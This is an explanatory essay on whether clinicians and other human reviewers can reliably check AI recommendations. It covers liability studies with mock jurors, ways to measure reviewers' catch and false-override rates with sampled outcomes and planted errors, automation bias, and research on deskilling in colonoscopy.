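*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, May 2026) argues that clinician review is shifting responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Relying on this review assumes that doctors who are already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably find errors in complex software. Doctors who can't do both still become the final guarantors of the software's safety. Many of the tools have had little outside scrutiny, because hospitals often develop risk scores themselves and general-purpose language models are often unregulated.

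In one example, a doctor examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To override it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable.

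This difference can change the decision even if the doctor reads the scan perfectly. In the earlier thyroid example, where a missed cancer was ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy was worthwhile above a risk of about 9%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss after an override feel twice as bad to the doctor, the doctor's threshold drops to 1 in 21, or about 5%. A flag from the same tool raises a 2% risk to about 8%, so the doctor would order a biopsy that the patient would be better off without.

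The KevinMD opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) warns that contracts can make matters worse when doctors agree in writing that the judgement is theirs alone. Its author, who used to give independent medical opinions for legal cases in Texas, says from experience that real review requires a framework, the records, enough time to compare them, and the authority to reach one's own decision. Someone who signs a finished note without these is liable as its reviewer despite having had no way to review it.

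*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the usual arrangement may reduce clinicians to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving them legally accountable for the decision.

### The case for leaving it with the doctor

Medical Protection (2025), which supports health professionals facing legal claims, gives the usual reasons for clinician sign-off: people contribute professional judgement, context and accountability. The argument from context is strong because a doctor can examine the patient, ask another question and notice that an important finding is missing from the notes. The AI's developer cannot do any of this for an individual patient.

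Holding doctors responsible for the final decision gives them a reason to check the AI's recommendation. If only the developer were held responsible for missed errors, a busy doctor would risk less by clicking "accept" without checking. Patients also need someone who can explain the decision and change it when new symptoms appear, and that person is hard to find if responsibility is spread among a hospital, a software company and whoever supplied the data.

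Medical Protection itself questions how strong a link the clinician is, since clinicians make diagnostic errors too. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), Price argues that giving the physician final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality" of modern medical technology and practice, and that standards should account for differences among the people who review AI and in the situations they face.

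The arguments for holding doctors responsible are convincing for mistakes that a careful doctor could have found, such as a diagnosis that contradicts the examination. They don't justify holding the doctor responsible for a faulty software update or an error in the training data. It would be better to hold the doctor responsible for the review, and the developer or hospital responsible for faults that a reasonable review could not have detected.

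### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

Verdicts on medical AI are scarce, and most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers ask members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied only what they told participants about AI.

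Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story involved no AI. Half did when both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI found it but the radiologist did not.

Part of this increase may be fair. A radiologist who ignores a specific, correct warning has had more help than one who got no warning, so the miss is harder to excuse. But jurors only judge rejections that ended badly. They don't hear about rejected false alarms, which presumably made up many of the alerts that radiologists dismissed in the German screening programme.

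When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants acting as jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to one-third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often treat AI as magic that gets everything right.

The same researchers then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected how people judged a missed diagnosis. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, published in March 2026, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. Others read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist who looked once had failed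 in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice.

Making an independent judgement first may therefore protect doctors legally as well as limit anchoring. The experiment can't separate the effect of judging first from the effect of looking twice. The second reading also didn't help the patient, since both radiologists missed the same bleed. A hospital could adopt two readings mainly for legal protection and make the second one a formality.

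The researcher Grayson Baird described radiologists' incentive to defer to AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." When radiologists defer to false alarms, patients go through follow-up tests and anxiety.

### The same dose, with and against the AI's advice

Jurors may blame a doctor for rejecting AI advice or for departing from normal treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) separates these two reasons for blame. It repeats a 2020 US experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and extends it to Germany, where court-appointed experts strongly influence malpractice verdicts.

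Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy had harmed her. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings.

| Dose the patient received | US public | German doctors | German public |
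|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard, as the AI advised** | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| **Standard, against the AI's advice** | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| **Nonstandard, as the AI advised** | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| **Nonstandard, against the AI's advice** | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, which is clearly a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

The US public rated the doctor's dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had advised it, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. German doctors rated a nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had advised it, but the AI's support made no significant difference to their rating of the standard dose. The German public rated the standard dose significantly higher when the AI had advised it, but not a nonstandard one.

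Doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose got the lowest ratings in every group. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, doctors got similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected its advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. The results suggest that a reviewer can more easily defend a harmful decision if the AI recommended it.

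The differences are modest. Even the lowest ratings were above the middle of the scale, so participants on average considered every version of the doctor fairly reasonable. The researchers tested only one cancer case, and they excluded nearly half of the 2,291 US participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. The German doctors came from four academic hospitals and may not judge as court experts do. In all these experiments, people answered without hearing witnesses or deliberating as a jury.

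### What an organisation has to grant

A hospital or airline can't control a court's decision, but it controls much of what happens to a reviewer before any case reaches court. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart shows who is supposed to decide but doesn't show what happens to those people when they disagree with the software.

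The organisation should state in writing that nobody will lose pay, face discipline or get a worse appraisal for rejecting an AI recommendation if the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, even if the AI was right. It can still investigate a doctor who often rejects good advice, provided it also investigates one who often accepts bad advice. An airline would weaken its dispatchers' authority if it set them a target for accepting Flyways routes, and a delivery company would weaken its couriers' authority if it docked their pay for changing the stop order. The protection should also cover legal costs, and no contract should make the doctor solely responsible for the tool's output.

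If a rejection takes three minutes to write up and an acceptance takes one click, a doctor who rejects 20 alerts in a day spends an extra hour on paperwork, which encourages doctors to accept. Requiring the same short record for both decisions removes this incentive. The record could contain the doctor's first judgement, the AI's output, the evidence checked and the final decision. For the thyroid nodule, the doctor would then have to justify doing the biopsy as well as not doing it. The software should save the first judgement before it shows the AI's answer, so that nobody can fill it in afterwards. It should also record which version of the tool was used.

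One named person should be responsible for dealing with the tool's faults, with the authority to suspend it, warn everyone who uses it and make the developer respond. Individual reviewers see too few cases to tell a fault from bad luck. If an update doubled the share of cancers that a tool misses, from 10% to 20%, a doctor whose patients include 30 with cancer in a year would expect six misses instead of three, which could easily be chance. A hospital network with 3,000 such patients would expect 600 instead of 300, an increase too large to put down to chance. The contract with the developer should specify who pays for faults that reviewers could not reasonably have found.

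The map company has to make someone responsible for checking reports of dangerous roads and let that person remove a road from its directions the same day. Unless they drive for work, drivers have no employer or hospital to appoint someone to do this.

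## How to tell whether review is working

In June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in The Lancet that human review of medical AI "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals". They blame time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints, and say that in many poorer countries, doctors see so many patients that constant human review is unrealistic. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces the article's summary.

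Their article is an argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. A clinic or delivery company can find out by checking whether its reviewers reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Reviewers who reject both at the same rate contribute nothing, even if their paperwork is complete.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose an AI tool is wrong in 8 of 100 cases, and two teams of reviewers each override it five times. Team A overrides five wrong answers. Team B overrides one wrong answer and four right ones. Assume that a team corrects every error it catches, and that overriding a right answer always produces an error.

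| | No review | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Override rate** | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| **Catch rate** | 0% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| **False override rate** | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| **Errors left** | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Team A removes more than half of the errors, while team B does worse than the AI alone. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the teams apart, and setting a target for overrides could make things worse. If the manager told team B to override at least eight answers, the team could meet the target by rejecting three more at random. Those three answers would probably be right, so team B would end up with 14 errors.

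The override rate still sets an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a tool is wrong in 8% of cases and reviewers override only 1%, they have caught at most one error in eight, even if every override was justified. The override rate can therefore show that review is failing if it is very low, but it can't confirm that review is working. The clinic needs to know the tool's error rate on its own patients, since the developer may have measured it on different ones.

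### Checking decisions against outcomes

The most direct way to measure the catch rate and the false override rate is to compare reviewers' decisions with what later turned out to be true. But the decision often determines whether anyone finds out. A patient will probably have a biopsy if the doctor accepts a cancer alert, but may not if the doctor rejects it.

A hospital can reduce this problem by randomly sampling both accepted and rejected recommendations. Experts who don't know what the AI recommended or the reviewer decided can then work out the right answers from the full records, including later results.

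Suppose doctors accept 9,500 recommendations in a year and reject 500. The experts check 300 of the accepted ones and find that 6 were wrong (2%). They also check 100 of the rejected ones and find that 40 were wrong (40%). At these rates, the doctors accepted about 190 wrong recommendations over the year and rejected about 200, so their catch rate was 200 out of 390, or 51%. They also rejected about 300 of the 9,610 correct recommendations, a false override rate of 3.1%.

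Adding the two samples together gives a much too high catch rate of 87% (40 of 46 errors), because the experts checked one in five rejections but only about one in 32 acceptances.

Even the correct estimate is rough. Six errors among 300 accepted recommendations are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.9% to 4.3%, which means a catch rate between about a third and 70%. The hospital can narrow this range mainly by checking more accepted recommendations, rather than more rejected ones.

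An average can also hide a group of patients for whom review fails. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can miss harms to people who are disadvantaged in more than one way. The hospital should therefore calculate both rates separately for each patient group, and take larger samples from small groups. A delivery company could do the same for each type of vehicle, since a route that suits a small van may not suit a lorry.

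Drivers rarely find out how the route they didn't take would have gone, but a company can learn some of this from its other vehicles. If one driver refuses a detour and a colleague takes it ten minutes later, the company learns roughly how long the detour would have taken the first driver. It should also check the reason for the refusal, if the driver recorded one, because a refusal can be sensible even if the colleague gets through.

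### Planting errors without risk

Checking outcomes can take years, and an accurate tool may make too few errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. Planting errors in the recommendations gives an answer sooner because the organisers know which ones are wrong.

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues that shows one way to test review. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed them before "sending" the replies. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. If that range covers the four errors, only 25% to 35% of the doctors caught each one.

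A hospital that runs its own test will also need to know how precise the result is. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, but another set of 60 could easily have given a somewhat different figure. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the catch rate (0.75), n is the number of planted errors (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 63% to 84%. If the hospital requires a catch rate of at least 70%, this test doesn't show that its reviewers meet that requirement. At the same catch rate, a test with 20 planted errors would give a wider interval, from 53% to 89%, and a test with 240 would give a narrower one, from 69% to 80%.

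The formula treats the 60 decisions as independent. If six reviewers each see ten errors, a very careful or careless reviewer affects ten results at once, so the true uncertainty is greater. A modest correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same reviewer widens the interval to about 58% to 87%. Having more reviewers each see fewer errors gives a better estimate of how the whole department performs.

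The safest material for a medical test is old cases with confirmed diagnoses, shown in a copy of the software that can't send orders or change records. To test people during normal work, a hospital can put invented patients in the worklist. The software should block any order for these patients and reveal the error as soon as the reviewer has decided. Someone also has to make sure the extra cases don't delay care for real patients.

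Dispatchers can replay a past day's weather and traffic in a training system that can't file flight plans. Couriers can check a planned route at a desk and learn of its errors before they load the van. Drivers can judge routes in a simulator or on a screen in a parked car. Nobody should send a false direction to a moving vehicle on a public road, even if the error seems harmless, because the driver may brake or turn suddenly.

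The test should also include correct recommendations, or someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The error rate should be realistic, such as 2%, because reviewers who expect many errors look harder. At that rate, 60 planted errors require 3,000 cases, which 20 reviewers could split so that each gets 150 cases and three errors.

Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the tool's real ones. An absurd drug dose is easy to spot, but a tool may more often miss a small tumour or send a van to a shop that hasn't opened. Past errors that reached patients or caused failed deliveries make good test cases, as long as the reviewers don't remember them. Gaube and colleagues suggest using a library of cases to teach doctors what a tool gets wrong. A hospital that does this should keep a separate set of cases for testing.

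Reviewers should know that the organisation runs these tests, but not when. They should also know that a low score will lead to changes in workload, training or software before anyone considers discipline. Otherwise they may reject more correct recommendations to be safe. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that their web-based experiment could not fully capture the risk of real decisions, and the same limitation applies to any test that participants recognise as a test.

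### Comparing review time with the task

An organisation can often tell that review must be superficial before counting any errors. It first needs to time people doing every step of the check properly on a sample of cases. Reading an AI's proposed diagnosis might take 20 seconds, opening the test results another 20, and comparing them with the notes 50, for a total of 90 seconds.

If a doctor receives 60 proposals in a shift, checking them all would take 90 minutes. If the schedule allows only 20 minutes, the doctor can check 13 properly, and reminders to be careful don't make up the 70-minute shortfall. The doctor can skip most of the steps, finish late or leave some proposals unreviewed. A manager who demands 60 signatures is in effect asking the doctor to skip most of the steps.

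Software can also record how long each review takes. If the median is 12 seconds for a check that needs 90, most approvals can't include the whole check. A single short review is much weaker evidence of a skipped check, because an experienced doctor may recognise an easy case at once. Long reviews aren't necessarily careful, since the doctor may have answered the phone with the case still open, and people will learn to leave cases open if managers reward long reviews.

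A manager can learn more from how review time varies between cases than from the average. During a planted-error test, good reviewers should usually spend longer on wrong recommendations than on equally difficult correct ones. If the times are the same, reviewers may be missing the errors or spotting them immediately, and the catch rate shows which is more likely.

### Recording the answer before and after

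If reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's, the organisation can compare it with the final decision to see whether the AI improved reviewers' answers and whether reviewers corrected the AI.

Suppose a doctor and an AI tool disagree in 100 cases, and later results show that the AI was right in 70, the doctor in 20 and neither in 10. A doctor who always switched to the AI's answer would be right in 70 of these cases, and one who never switched would be right in 20. A doctor who switched in 60 of the 70 cases where the AI was right, but in only 5 of the 20 where the doctor's first answer was right, would be right in 75.

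The last doctor reviews well, but gets only five more cases right than someone who accepts everything. The hospital can compare that gain with the cost of the doctor's time. It can also compare the doctor's two kinds of mistake to see whether the doctor should trust the AI more or less. This doctor gets ten cases wrong by rejecting right answers and five by accepting wrong ones.

Even without confirmed diagnoses, a hospital can look for signs of poor review in how often doctors change their answers when the AI disagrees. If they always change them, their review has no effect on those cases, and if they never do, they probably aren't using the AI's answers at all. But the hospital can't use this record to find errors that the doctor and the AI share, so it still needs outcomes or planted errors.

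Recording a first answer doesn't guarantee that doctors will notice a faulty tool. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring doctors to make their own assessment did not improve their oversight of an AI. The paper also suggests that this practice may help preserve doctors' diagnostic skills, although it takes more time. The hospital can at least use the first answers to measure those skills over the years.

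### Why experience may not correct misplaced trust

Reviewers who see the outcome of each decision should learn when to distrust an AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 doctors in total.

Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

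The AI's labels were wrong because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
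|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: patients given the drug** | 89% | 56% |
| **Experiment 1: effectiveness rating** | 69.5 | 51 |
| **Experiment 2: patients given the drug** | 78% | 37% |
| **Experiment 2: effectiveness rating** | 67.6 | 47.2 |

After seeing all 60 results, the 105 doctors in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Vinas and colleagues did not ask the 118 doctors in the second experiment for this rating, but those doctors still rated the useless drug as more effective for patients labeled "highly sensitive".

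The doctors' own choices helped make the labels look right. At the average rates in the first experiment, a doctor would give the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, and 14 in the second. A doctor who compared these totals would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients well.

The doctor would have to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label to discover the mistake. But only about three "highly sensitive" patients went without the drug, too few to learn much from. In the second experiment, a doctor would see about 16 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and 8 in the other, only because more patients in the first group got the drug.

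The experiments were much simpler than medical practice. Doctors had no patient histories and only two choices. The researchers also relied on participants to report their profession truthfully. The instructions didn't mention whether anyone had validated the AI, and *Doctors vs. Algorithms* notes that participants probably assumed somebody had. This assumption was reasonable at first, but the results should have weakened it.

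The effect may have little to do with AI in particular. An earlier study by the same researchers found a similar pattern among members of the public, even though it didn't describe the labels as coming from an AI. In the first experiment with doctors, neither their rating of the AI's reliability nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug.

Aranzazu Viñas, the lead author, told Digital Health Insights (*Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence*, 2026) that training in critical thinking can reduce this kind of mistake. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings also help, but its experiments tested non-experts on a simulated medical task. A hospital could tackle the cause more directly by combining many doctors' results and showing recovery rates for treated and untreated patients under each label. It would still need to make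 sure the two groups were otherwise similar.

A driver who takes every suggested shortcut has the same problem. Many quick trips can make the app seem reliable, even if the usual road would have been just as quick.

### Losing the ability to check

Deskilling can make a review worse over the years even if its procedure stays the same. The only direct evidence of deskilling among doctors that Sánchez found comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors there. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths, and from then on it was on or off depending on the date of the examination.

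The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of the 648 after it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

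Something other than the AI may have caused this drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors with more patients may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they inspect the bowel. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

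Differences in age and sex don't explain the drop. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, and the drop remained after statistical adjustment. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first, although after adjustment the difference could have been due to chance. Deskilling might explain the lower rate if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, but so might a change in patients or workload.

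A hospital that compared the 25.3% with AI to the 22.4% without it would think the AI had helped its doctors. If it compared the 25.3% with the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced, it would see no benefit. Budzyń and colleagues think some trials may have overestimated AI's benefit because doctors who had been using AI had become worse at working without it. A hospital should therefore measure how well its reviewers work unaided before it installs a tool.

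Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
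|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, but the confidence interval ran from 24% lower to 12% higher, so the study doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. It included only six experienced doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did fewer than 20 examinations in the last period.

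The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing their skill. Patients would still be at risk whenever the AI was off or missed a growth.

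In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and the best doctors improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal", but doctors could have improved over three years for many other reasons. AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors and used existing records.

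Where doctors can safely work without the AI, a hospital can watch for deskilling by turning it off on randomly chosen days. It would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a decline as large as the Polish one. A department can collect that many, but a single doctor's results over a few months would mostly reflect chance.

Drivers who rely on navigation may also lose some of the knowledge they need to question it. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers on virtual navigation tasks. Those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime.

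This is weak evidence that GPS causes the loss, because the group had only 13 people and nobody assigned them to use or avoid GPS. People whose memory was getting worse may have started using it more. The loss could still make review harder, because a driver without a rough mental map can only follow the screen or look for signs, and may not notice when a direction leads away from the destination.

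A delivery company could occasionally ask couriers to plan a familiar round themselves before they see the computed order, and check whether their plans get worse over the years. Other drivers can try a familiar trip without directions, using the app only for traffic warnings.

### Warning signs and remedies

Sometimes the right remedy is to remove the review step. If reviewers still cause more harm than they prevent after getting more time, better evidence and training, the AI's recommendations are safer without them, as the break-even formula shows. If the law or a contract requires a person's approval, the organisation has to keep improving the review or stop using the tool.

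Removing review makes sense only if the AI is safe enough on its own. If it isn't, and reviewers can't catch its errors, the organisation should remove the tool, not the review. Someone must still monitor a tool when its individual recommendations aren't reviewed. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed to do this than doctors treating patients under time pressure. Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and want more of the liability to fall on the organisations that design and use them.

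| Warning sign | What it may mean | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **The override rate is far below the tool's error rate** | Reviewers miss most errors, or the tool has improved | Check a random sample of accepted recommendations, then run a planted-error test |
| **Reviewers reject right and wrong recommendations about equally often** | They have no useful evidence, or they aren't using it | Provide independent evidence; if the rates stay close, remove the review step or the tool |
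| **Reviews take much less time than a proper check** | The workload is too high, or most cases are very easy | Review fewer cases and allow the full time for each |
| **Doctors switch to the AI's answer whenever it disagrees** | They trust it too much, or they fear blame for rejecting it | Practise on the tool's known errors and protect reasonable rejections |
| **Reviewers do well in tests, but serious errors still get through** | The planted errors are too easy, or reviewers recognise the tests | Build new tests from the tool's real errors and run them during normal work |
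| **The catch rate is much lower for one patient group or type of vehicle** | Reviewers lack relevant knowledge, or the tool's errors there are harder to see | Send those cases to a specialist, or stop using the tool for them |
| **The override rate changes suddenly after a software update** | The tool has changed, or reviewers' habits have | Check a new sample at once and restore the old version if errors have increased |
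| **First answers or results on AI-free days get worse** | Reviewers are losing skill or attention, or the cases are harder | Compare the cases and workload, then schedule regular unaided practice |
| **A driver gets a recommendation with no time or means to check it** | Nobody can review it properly at that point | Check the route before departure, or have the map company verify it |
| **Review still leaves more harm than the AI alone after repeated improvements** | Wrong rejections outweigh the errors that reviewers correct | Remove the review step where the law allows, and monitor the tool centrally |
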